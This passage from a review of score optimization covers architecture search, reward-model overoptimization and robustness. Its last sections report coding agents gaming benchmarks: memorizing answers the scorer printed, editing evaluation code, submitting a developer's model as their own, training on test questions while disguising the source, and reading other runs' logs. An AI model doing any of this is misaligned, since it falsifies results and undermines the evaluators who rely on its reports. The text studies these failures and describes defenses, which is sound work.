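Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, used Ying and colleagues' table to simulate a search with an unlimited budget. They chose the design with the highest validation accuracy among all 423,624, using one training run for each, and repeated this 100 times. The chosen designs averaged 95.13% on validation and 94.18% on the test set. A perfect optimizer of this score would therefore fall 0.14 points short of the table's best test accuracy, 94.32%. The real shortfall is probably smaller,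 because the 94.32% is itself the highest of 423,624 averages and so includes some luck. (The larger gap between validation and test accuracy may partly reflect different pictures.)

Searching too little lowered accuracy more than noise did here. After 2,000 candidates, random search averaged 93.66% on the test set and evolution averaged 93.97%.

Selection can still occasionally do worse than no selection. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies training settings, which people also often choose by validation error. The harm was usually mild, but in about 10% of cases the selected settings did worse on new data than the default or the first ones tried.

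### Attributes missing from the score

Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise in a score, but it can't make up for an attribute that people left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which such an omission can cause arbitrarily large harm.

In their model, people value all $L$ attributes of the world, but a fixed score counts only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. Raising any attribute increases people's utility $U$ but also uses more of some limited resource, so the attributes can't all increase forever. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ measures how far the state exceeds the available resources. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

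The main theorem concerns the set of states that are possible and have a utility of at least $u$:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

Suppose that this set is compact for every $u$, which here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then fully optimizing the score will leave utility at or below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any score that rises with the attributes it counts, and for any method of optimizing it. Conversely, if the set isn't compact, some incomplete score can be optimized without guaranteeing such a loss.

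Their example is a system that recommends videos and articles. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement quality. The starting values below are invented.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Utility |
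|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The score and utility rise together at first, because the scored attributes are scarce and a little diversity adds a lot of revenue. After the midpoint, each further gain in the score lowers utility.

The loss in this example is limited because no attribute can go below zero. Without that floor, the loss can be unlimited. Suppose two attributes, $a$ and $c$, both start at zero, the constraint is $e^a + e^c \le 2$, utility is $a + c$, and the score is $a$. Utility has fallen to −4.4 when the score reaches 0.69, and to −7.4 when it reaches 0.693. The score can never exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.6931, but utility falls without limit as the score approaches it.

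Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. If the system has to hold the omitted attributes constant, any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. People can also change the score as conditions change, choosing at each stage the attributes that bring the most utility for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right choice at the start. At the midpoint, all four attributes are equally worth improving, and people should stop. This second remedy works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Without the first condition, the only safe policy is to switch the system off immediately.

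Architecture search only partly fits the theorem's assumptions. Accuracy does often compete with other attributes, and ASI-Arch's best designs trained more slowly and used more memory than DeltaNet. But a menu is finite and hardware limits the size of candidates, so the loss can't grow forever. A search also usually stops long before it has fully optimized its score. Some omitted attributes may even improve. Real and colleagues' evolution, for example, found networks that needed less computation, although computation wasn't part of the score. The theorem is therefore a reason to look for trade-offs rather than a prediction of disaster. Liu, An and colleagues' rule against designs that train much more slowly than the baseline resembles the first remedy, because it keeps training speed, which is outside the score, from getting much worse.

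Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a score is safe to optimize. They call it unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This turns out to be a very strict condition when the system can choose at random among its options. Take three designs:

| Design | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
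| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

The score ranks designs A, B and C correctly. But choosing A or C with equal probability gives an expected score of 1.5 and an expected true reward of 1.5. Switching from this mixture to B raises the score to 2 and lowers the true reward to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all possible random policies, a score can be unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when either the score or the true reward is constant.

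For a finite set of options, useful unhackable scores always exist. In the example, a search that must return A, B or C can't raise the score by moving to a worse design. Most architecture searches return a single design from a finite set, so the score only has to rank the designs correctly. Real scores often fail to do this. Among Li and Talwalkar's four candidates, the one with the highest accuracy after 100 passes finished last.

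### Optimizing too hard

The best-known measurements of a score failing under heavy optimization come from training language models on human feedback. A reward model usually produces the score. This is a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a system optimizes such a score too far.

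Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges and treated its output as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the larger model's comparisons of pairs of answers and used them as proxies. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the true reward. One method was best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest, and the other was reinforcement learning.

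They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-$n$, it is

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is nearly the selection-bits count in other units, since $\ln n$ is $\log_2 n$ converted from bits to nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the true reward:

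$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimization reduces it. The table uses the best-of-$n$ formula with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$.

| Answers to choose from ($n$) | KL (nats) | $d$ | True reward |
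|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.40 |

The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, in this case at 43 answers. Beyond that, the answers the proxy scores highest get worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. That is much stronger evidence than a fit to data they had already seen.

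Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More training data also reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Making the language model larger hardly changed where the true reward peaked, but this result comes from only two model sizes. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar effect, so KL divergence can't be used to compare different methods of optimization.

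To explain the curves, Gao and colleagues use a classification of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. It has four kinds, which also apply to architecture search:

- **Regressional:** the score is the goal plus noise, so selection picks partly for noise. The winner's curse is an example.
- **Extremal:** the score tracks the goal over an ordinary range but not at extreme values. Longer answers may be better up to a point, for instance, and a reward model may wrongly learn that longer is always better.
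- **Causal:** the score and the goal are correlated, but raising one doesn't raise the other. If a proxy for accuracy works only because both rise with network size, a change that raises the proxy at a fixed size gains nothing.
- **Adversarial:** the system being scored manipulates the score.

The regressional kind, when the noise is independent and follows a bell curve, is Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, which never reverses the gain. The true reward did fall in these experiments, so Gao and colleagues attribute that mainly to the extremal kind. They thought their models were too weak to produce the adversarial kind and warned that the formulas might not hold for stronger models.

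Later work found similar curves elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The formula from reinforcement learning still fit, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the general point that a proxy can track the true reward across a system's ordinary behavior but stop tracking it once training optimizes the proxy, leaving the system worse than before.

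A small error in the score can lead a system away from its intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that can collect a large reward at a final goal, but doing so commits it to a long stretch with little reward. If the score also gives a small reward for an intermediate step, the system can get a higher average reward by staying at that step instead of going on to the goal.

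A common remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that dividing the optimization into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final reward, so the tenth round would add far less than the second. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes gains that shrink with each round.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $M$ comparisons, and with a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain can't exceed

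$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. With $p = 1$ and no limit on $K$, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow 5.2. Five hundred times as much feedback therefore raises the ceiling by only 37%. Optimizing much beyond $K = \ln(pM)$ can't bring a meaningful gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

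They tested this with a 70-billion-weight model standing in for the person and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. The best true reward rose roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the data for that proxy show slow growth but not its exact formula.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also count bits, but their bits measure how much the designer has conveyed about what people want. They consider a very capable system that optimizes a fixed objective about outcomes in a complex environment. Under their conditions, the system will do much worse than random behavior unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. Random behavior is harmless in their model because causing great damage takes skill. Limiting the system's capability by the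 right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The argument applies more naturally to an agent with free use of a computer than to a search over a menu of cells, because the danger comes from acting on a complex environment.

### Over-optimization in architecture search

The arithmetic of bits and of selection on noise applies to any search that picks the highest score. The rise-and-fall curves, however, were measured only on language models' answers, so their formula and constants may differ for network designs.

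The problem may be milder here than with a reward model, partly because validation accuracy after full training is measured directly on real pictures, while a reward model is a learned guess. Ying and colleagues thought strong search methods were unlikely to overfit the validation score in their table, and the small shortfall Wen and colleagues found is consistent with this.

Learned predictors are more like reward models. Wen and colleagues fit a predictor to 172 trained designs, fully train the $K$ designs it rates highest, and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. Their method was far more efficient than evolution, but they note that test accuracy can fall as $K$ grows, because some designs rank higher on validation than on the test set.

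The closest match to Gao and colleagues' curve is DARTS moving away from the best of the 81 cells in Zela and colleagues' search space. The damage came from rounding the blend rather than from a reward model's mistakes, but anyone watching only the score would have had no reason to stop at the right time.

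## What does the score leave out, and what turned up when it was measured?

Even when a score is reliable, two networks with the same score can behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data. Chance details such as the random seed then determine which network people get, as they do when designs tie on a score.

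In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard human design, on ImageNet and changed only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. Ordinary accuracy hardly predicted which copies would be most accurate on corrupted pictures, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped. The standard deviation varied with the kind of corruption and was only 0.3 points for pictures that were too bright.

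In an underspecified problem, a network that behaves well can score as highly as one that behaves badly, so choosing the better one need not reduce accuracy. This differs from a conflict between the score and the goal. As an example of such a conflict, D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks do predict cancer in the test pictures, so a network that ignores them scores lower.

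Those 50 networks shared one architecture. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared 3,000 vision transformers with different architectures on eight collections of unusual pictures, such as sketches and photographs with added noise. Within their three search spaces, the accuracy gap between the best and worst designs averaged only 1.39 points on ordinary pictures. On the unusual pictures, it averaged 3.80 points and reached 11.85. The designs with the best ordinary accuracy for their size were generally not the best on unusual pictures. The networks took their weights from supernets, which can distort rankings, so the exact figures may not hold for networks trained separately.

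### Pictures altered to mislead

An adversarial attack makes small changes to a picture, often too small for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Steffen Jung, Jovita Lukasik and Margret Keuper ran four such attacks on all 6,466 distinct designs in Dong and Yang's menu. They also tested the designs on 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as blur and noise.

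To separate the effects of layout and size, the researchers compared the 408 designs that have exactly two 3-by-3 convolutions and no 1-by-1 convolutions, and therefore the same number of weights. Average accuracy under attack ranged from about 20% to about 40%. Most of the 20 most robust designs placed the two convolutions one after the other instead of side by side. The comparison covers every design of this kind, so it is strong evidence that layout affects robustness, at least for small networks without special defenses.

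Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, asked whether architecture search makes networks more vulnerable. They compared networks from ten search methods, including NASNet, AmoebaNet, ENAS and DARTS, with seven human designs, and trained them all with the same recipe. The searched networks were often slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures, but they were easier to attack. On CIFAR-10, an attack could make them give the label they had ranked least likely more than 75% of the time. They also lost about four percentage points more accuracy than the human designs when 20% of the CIFAR-100 training pictures had random labels.

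Pang and colleagues suggest that this happens because many searches select designs that train quickly. A network trains quickly when the slope of its loss reliably shows how to change the weights. They argue that the slope then also reliably shows how to change the picture, which many attacks rely on.

Making the DARTS cell deeper and replacing its skip connections with convolutions reduced the success rate of the attack aimed at the least likely label from 86.7% to 65.6%. However, the modified network was more vulnerable to bad training labels.

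The explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that stacked convolutions are more robust. But we can't tell from the comparison with human designs how much of the difference came from selection, because the searched networks also used different building blocks. Some of their vulnerability may come from the search space. Comparing the searched networks with many random designs from the same space would separate the two effects better.

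### Face recognition

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2022), Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues measured whether face recognition networks work equally well for men and women. They trained 29 existing architectures with various training settings, a total of 355 runs, on gender-balanced subsets of two photograph collections, CelebA and VGGFace2. Both collections label each person's perceived gender.

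A network of this kind converts each photograph into a list of numbers, and the closest match is the photograph with the most similar list. Error is the percentage of photographs whose closest match shows a different person. To measure fairness, Dooley and colleagues counted how many photographs of other people the network ranked ahead of a correct match. If two photographs of other people come first, the count is 2. The rank disparity is the difference between the average counts for men and women, and zero means equal treatment by this measure.

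Among networks with error below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. Choosing a network for its low error therefore did little to ensure low disparity. On VGGFace2, though, the very best networks had both low error and low disparity.

### Adding the missing property to the score

The natural response to these findings is to measure the missing property during the search and select for it. Such multi-objective searches usually have no single best design. Four of Dooley and colleagues' networks for VGGFace2 show why. The first came from a search, and people designed the other three. Lower is better in both columns.

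| Network | Error | Rank disparity |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC_301 | 3.66% | 0.23 |
| DPN | 3.56% | 0.27 |
| ReXNet | 4.09% | 0.27 |
| Swin | 5.47% | 0.38 |

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. SMAC_301 dominates ReXNet and Swin. Neither SMAC_301 nor DPN dominates the other, because DPN has lower error and SMAC_301 has lower disparity. These two form the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design dominates. A multi-objective search looks for the whole front, and people then choose a design from it.

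A simpler approach is to add the measures together with fixed weights. In this example, the weighted sum favors DPN if one point of error counts for more than 0.4 units of disparity, and SMAC_301 if it counts for less. But trying different weights may not reach every design on the front, according to *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025).

Suppose three designs have errors and disparities of (2, 10), (7, 7) and (10, 2), in invented units. All three are on the front. With equal weights of one half, their weighted sums are 6, 7 and 6. Any other weights that add up to one bring one of the outer designs below 6 and leave the balanced design at 7, so minimizing the weighted sum never selects the balanced design.

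Dooley and colleagues used a method, ParEGO, that avoids this problem. It varies the weights during the search and scores each design by

$$\max(\lambda_1 f_1, \lambda_2 f_2) + \rho\,(\lambda_1 f_1 + \lambda_2 f_2)$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two measures, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are their weights, and $\rho$ is a small constant, 0.05 in this case. With equal weights, the balanced design scores 3.5 + 0.35 = 3.85, and the other two each score 5 + 0.3 = 5.3. Lower scores are better, so the balanced design now ranks first.

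### How well it has worked

Dooley and colleagues searched 729 architectures based on DPN, together with training settings. On CelebA, the three resulting networks had lower error and lower disparity than every existing network with an error below 10%. On VGGFace2, the gain was much smaller, and the table shows DPN with slightly lower error than the searched networks. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the searched networks dominate all other accurate architectures on both collections.

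The search considered only gender, but its networks also had smaller disparities by race and age on two other collections, which suggests that it did more than exploit one measure. The search also tuned the training settings, so the architecture may be only part of the reason. Dooley and colleagues caution that making a network fairer doesn't resolve whether anyone should use face recognition for a given purpose.

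Robustness results depend heavily on which attack the score includes. Jung and colleagues ran the same search methods twice on Dong and Yang's menu of designs, scoring first accuracy on ordinary pictures and then accuracy under FGSM, an attack that changes the picture in a single step. The table shows the results for local search, which repeatedly moves to a better neighboring design. The last row gives the best result on the menu for each test separately, so its figures may come from different designs.

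| Score used in the search | Ordinary pictures | FGSM | PGD (many steps) | APGD (many adaptive steps) | Square (no access to slopes) | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 94.65% | 63.95% | 41.17% | 18.74% | 69.59% | 56.90% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 93.86% | 69.10% | 48.27% | 23.18% | 69.47% | 56.57% |
| Best on the menu | 94.68% | 69.24% | 58.85% | 54.02% | 73.61% | 58.55% |

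Changing the score raised accuracy under FGSM almost to the maximum and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one point. It also helped somewhat against PGD and APGD, two stronger attacks related to FGSM, but accuracy under them stayed far below the best on the menu. It made almost no difference to accuracy under the Square attack or on corrupted pictures.

A more recent search, *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026), had a similar result. It evolved an existing design using a score that combined ordinary accuracy with accuracy under FGSM. After longer training, the winning network correctly classified 93.47% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, against 95.55% for the starting design. Of the pictures each network had classified correctly, the winner got 47.88% right under FGSM, against 39.73% for the starting design. Under PGD, however, the winner's accuracy was 0.13% and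 the starting design's was zero. Valentim and colleagues say it would be misleading to call the network robust.

Valentim and colleagues then trained both networks on attacked pictures, which is the standard defense. The starting design now did better against a strong set of attacks of the kind used in the search, scoring 47.13% to the evolved network's 40.40%. The evolved network did better by about ten points against attacks that limit the total change to a picture instead of the change to each pixel. It was about eight times as large as the starting design, and they suspect that the shared training recipe suited it less well.

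Size and speed are easier to add to the score, because a program can count a network's weights or time it directly. Of the two searches for linear attention described earlier, ASI-Arch had a language model rate efficiency and found slower designs. Liu, An and colleagues set a limit on training time and still improved on the human design. The two projects differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that direct measurement helps.

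Searches now routinely select for several properties. The surveys *HERCULES* (2026) and *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describe many that score robustness, some alongside hardware demands. *HERCULES* also describes a new benchmark that covers designs from Dong and Yang's menu after they have been trained on attacked pictures. This benchmark is closer to how people would use such networks than Jung and colleagues' tests of undefended ones.

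### What language-model tests missed

Language-model designs can also score the same on common tests but differ elsewhere. MiniMax (2026), a Chinese AI company, compared two versions of its M2 model, which people designed without a search program. One version used full attention, the standard kind. The other limited some of its attention to a sliding window of nearby tokens, which takes less computation.

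| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Extracting words from 32,000 tokens of text | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Extracting words from 128,000 tokens of text | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating with reference material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

A search that scored only the first three tests would have rated the designs equal, or ranked the sliding windows higher if it also counted compute. MiniMax kept full attention. According to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, the company later returned to a form of attention that uses less compute for its next model.

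Linear attention, too, is weak at recalling earlier text. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) studies models that mix linear and full attention, and reports that their ratio affects recall and general text prediction differently. A score based only on text prediction is therefore a poor guide to the right mix.

The weak recall of linear-attention models may not be due entirely to their architecture. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) describes two changes to training that improve it. One repeats sentences within the training text, and the other gives more weight to words that depend on the earlier context. Both narrowed the gap with standard attention without changing the architecture or the amount of training, though general text prediction became slightly worse. A search that trains every candidate in the standard way could therefore reject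 a design for a weakness that different training would reduce.

### Properties that are hard to measure or hard to think of

Adding a property to the score requires a measurement that can distinguish between candidates. Valentim and colleagues used a weak attack partly because a strong one would have reduced almost every undefended network's score to near zero, and the search could not have told them apart. Their measure also counted only pictures that a network had classified correctly before the attack, so a network that gave nearly every picture the same label could appear very robust. They had to add a rule that penalized any network giving one label more than 90% of the time.

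Other properties depend on human judgment. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) points out that a search for speech systems that are both fair and good must evaluate many candidates, which is impractical if people have to listen to each one. It recommends replacing the listeners with automatic scores, but these would be proxies, and a search can exploit a proxy's errors.

A single name, such as "robustness", can also cover several properties. Jung and colleagues found that a design's accuracy ranking on one kind of corrupted picture was a poor predictor of its ranking on another. Someone who adds robustness to a score by testing only on blurred pictures may therefore learn almost nothing about how well a design handles noise.

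Someone has to think of a property before it can be measured. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who leads pretraining at MiniMax, describes how the company missed one. An earlier model that mixed linear and full attention had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time. The team noticed only at a larger scale that the mixed model was worse at multi-step reasoning. They built a measure of this weakness and improved the design until the gap seemed to close. But Sun did not know whether the measure would still track real performance in larger models, or whether the design had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

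The same difficulty applies to less familiar properties, such as whether people can read a model's reasoning. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) shows that someone can also deliberately hide weaknesses in an architecture.

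## What happens when the searcher can game its score?

Controllers, evolutionary searches and gradient methods adjust to a numerical score without access to the code that computes it. Such a search can still exploit a flaw in the score, as DARTS did when it filled its cells with skip connections, but only if the search space contains a design that benefits from the flaw and the search happens to find it. For example, no cell in Dong and Yang's search space can edit the test data.

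A language-model agent can read the scoring program and work out how to raise its score. It may need only one attempt to exploit a flaw, and it can use flaws unrelated to network design, such as an answer file left in a folder it can open. Several groups recorded this adversarial form of Goodhart's law in coding agents in 2026.

### One loop, two agents

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on a practical problem from an app that helps people memorize the Quran. Speech-recognition software transcribes a user's recording, with many errors. The agents had to write a program that identifies the verses in the transcript and splits it by verse, or rejects it if the user wasn't reciting. The data came from 258 real recordings, only four of which were not recitations.

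The finished program is a text-alignment algorithm, not a neural network, but the agents worked in the same keep-or-discard loop as autoresearch, with one file to edit and a fixed scoring program. An agent that edits a network's code has similar opportunities to exploit its score. The method would probably differ, since a validation set of thousands of pictures is too large to copy into a program by hand but easy to train on.

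The score adds up three kinds of error: identifying the wrong verses, assigning words to the wrong verse, and accepting a recording that isn't a recitation. Lower is better, and an empty program that rejects everything scores 2. Askarbekuly and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex three times each, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. The last column shows how many different verse numbers were written into each finished program.

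| Run | Experiments | Best score | Verse numbers in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 13 | 0.0875 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2 | 12 | 0.0852 | 0 |
| Claude Code 3 | 13 | 0.0621 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 30 | 0.0061 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 16 | 0.0101 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.0050 | 41 |

Codex's average error was less than a tenth of Claude's, yet all six runs found the same general method, which standardizes the spelling, uses short sequences of words to find the right chapter, and then aligns the text with the verses. After 13 experiments, the Codex runs were only modestly ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044. Most of their final advantage came later, when Codex wrote special cases for the remaining errors. One of its programs matched a single garbled transcript and returned its verse number. Claude refused to write such special cases and stopped when it made no more progress.

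A program that returned every official answer would have scored about 0.008, because the labels for two recordings were inconsistent. Two of the Codex scores were better than that.

The set-up made memorization easy. The scoring program tested the agents on the same recordings they worked with, and it printed the correct verse numbers whenever their program got a recording wrong. The Quran has about 6,200 verses, so each printed number carries up to 12.6 bits of information, while a decision to keep or discard a change carries at most one bit.

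The instructions did not prohibit memorizing answers. Askarbekuly and colleagues conclude that the agents inferred different unstated goals from the same text, and they warn against treating the difference as a lasting trait of either agent. Other work they describe supports this warning. SpecBench, a benchmark that ran both agents in similar long loops, found memorized lookup tables, and EvilGenie found both agents cheating on programming problems.

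### Four changes at once

For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues changed the set-up in four ways:

- They held out 107 of the recordings and let the agents work only with the other 151.
- The scoring program no longer printed the correct answers.
- They told both agents about the held-out recordings and warned that memorized answers would not help there.
- Each run started in a fresh copy of the project, with no access to other runs.

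The memorization stopped. Codex's finished programs now contained no verse numbers at all. The table shows average scores over three runs.

| Recordings scored | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The 151 used in the search | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| The 107 held out | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| The 107 held out, ignoring rejection errors | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex's much worse score in the second row comes from one mistake. Only two held-out recordings were not recitations, and one Codex run accepted one of them, which added 0.5 to that run's score. The last row leaves out this kind of error, so it compares the two agents' text alignment more reliably. Codex did better there, and its three runs were much closer together. Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected the opposite. Codex still drove its score on the visible recordings much lower than necessary, but this did not harm its results on new ones.

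Because all four changes happened together, nobody can tell which of them stopped the memorization. Hiding the correct answers might have been enough, since Codex had relied on them, but so might the warning. The held-out recordings could have changed the agents' behavior only if the agents knew about them, so their effect depends on the warning. In their conclusion, Askarbekuly and colleagues credit "one paragraph of disclosure", which is more than the experiment supports. Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 set-ups, or 96 runs with three per agent in each set-up. The researchers suggest starting with an experiment that varies only the warning.

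The program with the best held-out score came from a Codex run and has replaced the app's hand-built software. Its error score was 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the old software, but a single wrongly accepted recording added 0.5 to the old software's score. Without that error, the old software would have scored 0.26, making the new program's score about a third of the old one rather than a tenth.

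### Freezing the scorer

The agents in both studies could read the scoring program but not change it, so they could not cheat in the crudest way, by editing it. Agents do try this when they can. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to train a small language model that had learned only to predict text. The agents had to prepare it for a particular test, such as mathematics or programming. In early trials, a Codex agent edited the evaluation code to raise its score.

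Freezing the scorer did not stop Codex from memorizing verses, because memorization doesn't require changing the scorer. A frozen scorer will also score any network an agent submits, even one the agent didn't train. In PostTrainBench, an agent running the model Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train the network it had been given, then submitted the developer's finished version instead. The agent acknowledged this in a code comment.

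A search for faster training shows a subtler problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss on unseen text as fast as possible, and they may change both the architecture and the training. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, gave agents the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and let each spend up to $10,000 on improving it.

One agent, running GPT-5.5, stopped updating some of the network's layers once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which cut the time by roughly 0.5%. Another, running Claude Opus 4.8, kept training past the planned end and stopped once the loss reached the target. Both networks reached the target, so they met the scoring criterion. The speedrun's maintainer rejected both changes as brittle because they were fitted to that exact target.

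METR counts these as attempted reward hacking, but they are close to ordinary engineering. The maintainer considered freezing layers late in training a reasonable technique in itself. The same agents made changes that the maintainer would accept, such as shortening the attention window in the last stage of training, which saved about 0.6%.

### Holding out the test

A held-out test catches memorized answers if the agent can't obtain the test. In PostTrainBench, the tests were public and the agents had internet access, so the only barrier was a rule against training on them. Rank and colleagues had a language model audit the agents' code and data, and it flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Flagged runs received the score of the untrained network.

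Some of the cheating was blatant. An agent running MiniMax M2.5 downloaded all 448 questions of a science test, repeated them ten times in its training data, and wrote in a comment that the purpose was overfitting. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test questions into examples that it presented as synthetic, and in one case renamed the functions in them, apparently to hide the source. It also studied which questions its network got wrong and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. This copies no answers, but it still makes the test a poor measure of performance on new questions.

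Other cases may have been accidents. One test of how well a model calls software functions is stored online under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used it as training data without recognizing that it was a test. So an agent that can read the rules can still find a flaw by accident, as a blind search does.

Opus 4.6 had 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 runs, and the highest average score, 23.2%. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents find more ways to cheat. The evidence for a general pattern is weak, since the runner-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 21.6% with no flags. Even with cheating, the agents scored far below the human developers' own finished models, which averaged 51.1%. The best agent in a later version of *PostTrainBench* reached 27.9%.

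Banning known tricks one at a time is a slow defense. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, notes that several of PostTrainBench's rules are so specific that they look like responses to earlier cheating. Rank and colleagues say they revised their instructions after the early trials. Even so, Li, Jin and colleagues report in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) that the PostTrainBench team later had to audit its leaderboard again, because agents had built training data around test questions, trained on the outputs of outside models and submitted finished models as their own.

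Repeating measurements is a related safeguard, but it catches lucky results rather than cheating. METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared, as expected from the winner's curse. The brittle changes still showed gains because they did shorten the run.

### Isolating each run

Askarbekuly and colleagues added isolation because their agents kept finding information that nobody had meant to give them. One Codex run searched the project's shared version history, where it read logs from the first study and a solution that a Claude run was still working on. Claude Code twice saved advice for "future runs" in its long-term memory. Neither agent had been told not to do this.

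The researchers discarded the affected runs of the second study and restarted with fresh copies of the project, which contained no shared history or test data. The first study lacked this protection, so its runs could have read one another's work, although copying from Claude would not explain the verse numbers in Codex's programs.

A fresh copy of the project folder does not erase an agent's long-term memory, which is stored elsewhere. The only reason Claude's notes had no effect is that the agent looks them up by folder, and the researchers never reused a folder. They now recommend checking channels like this memory after every run.

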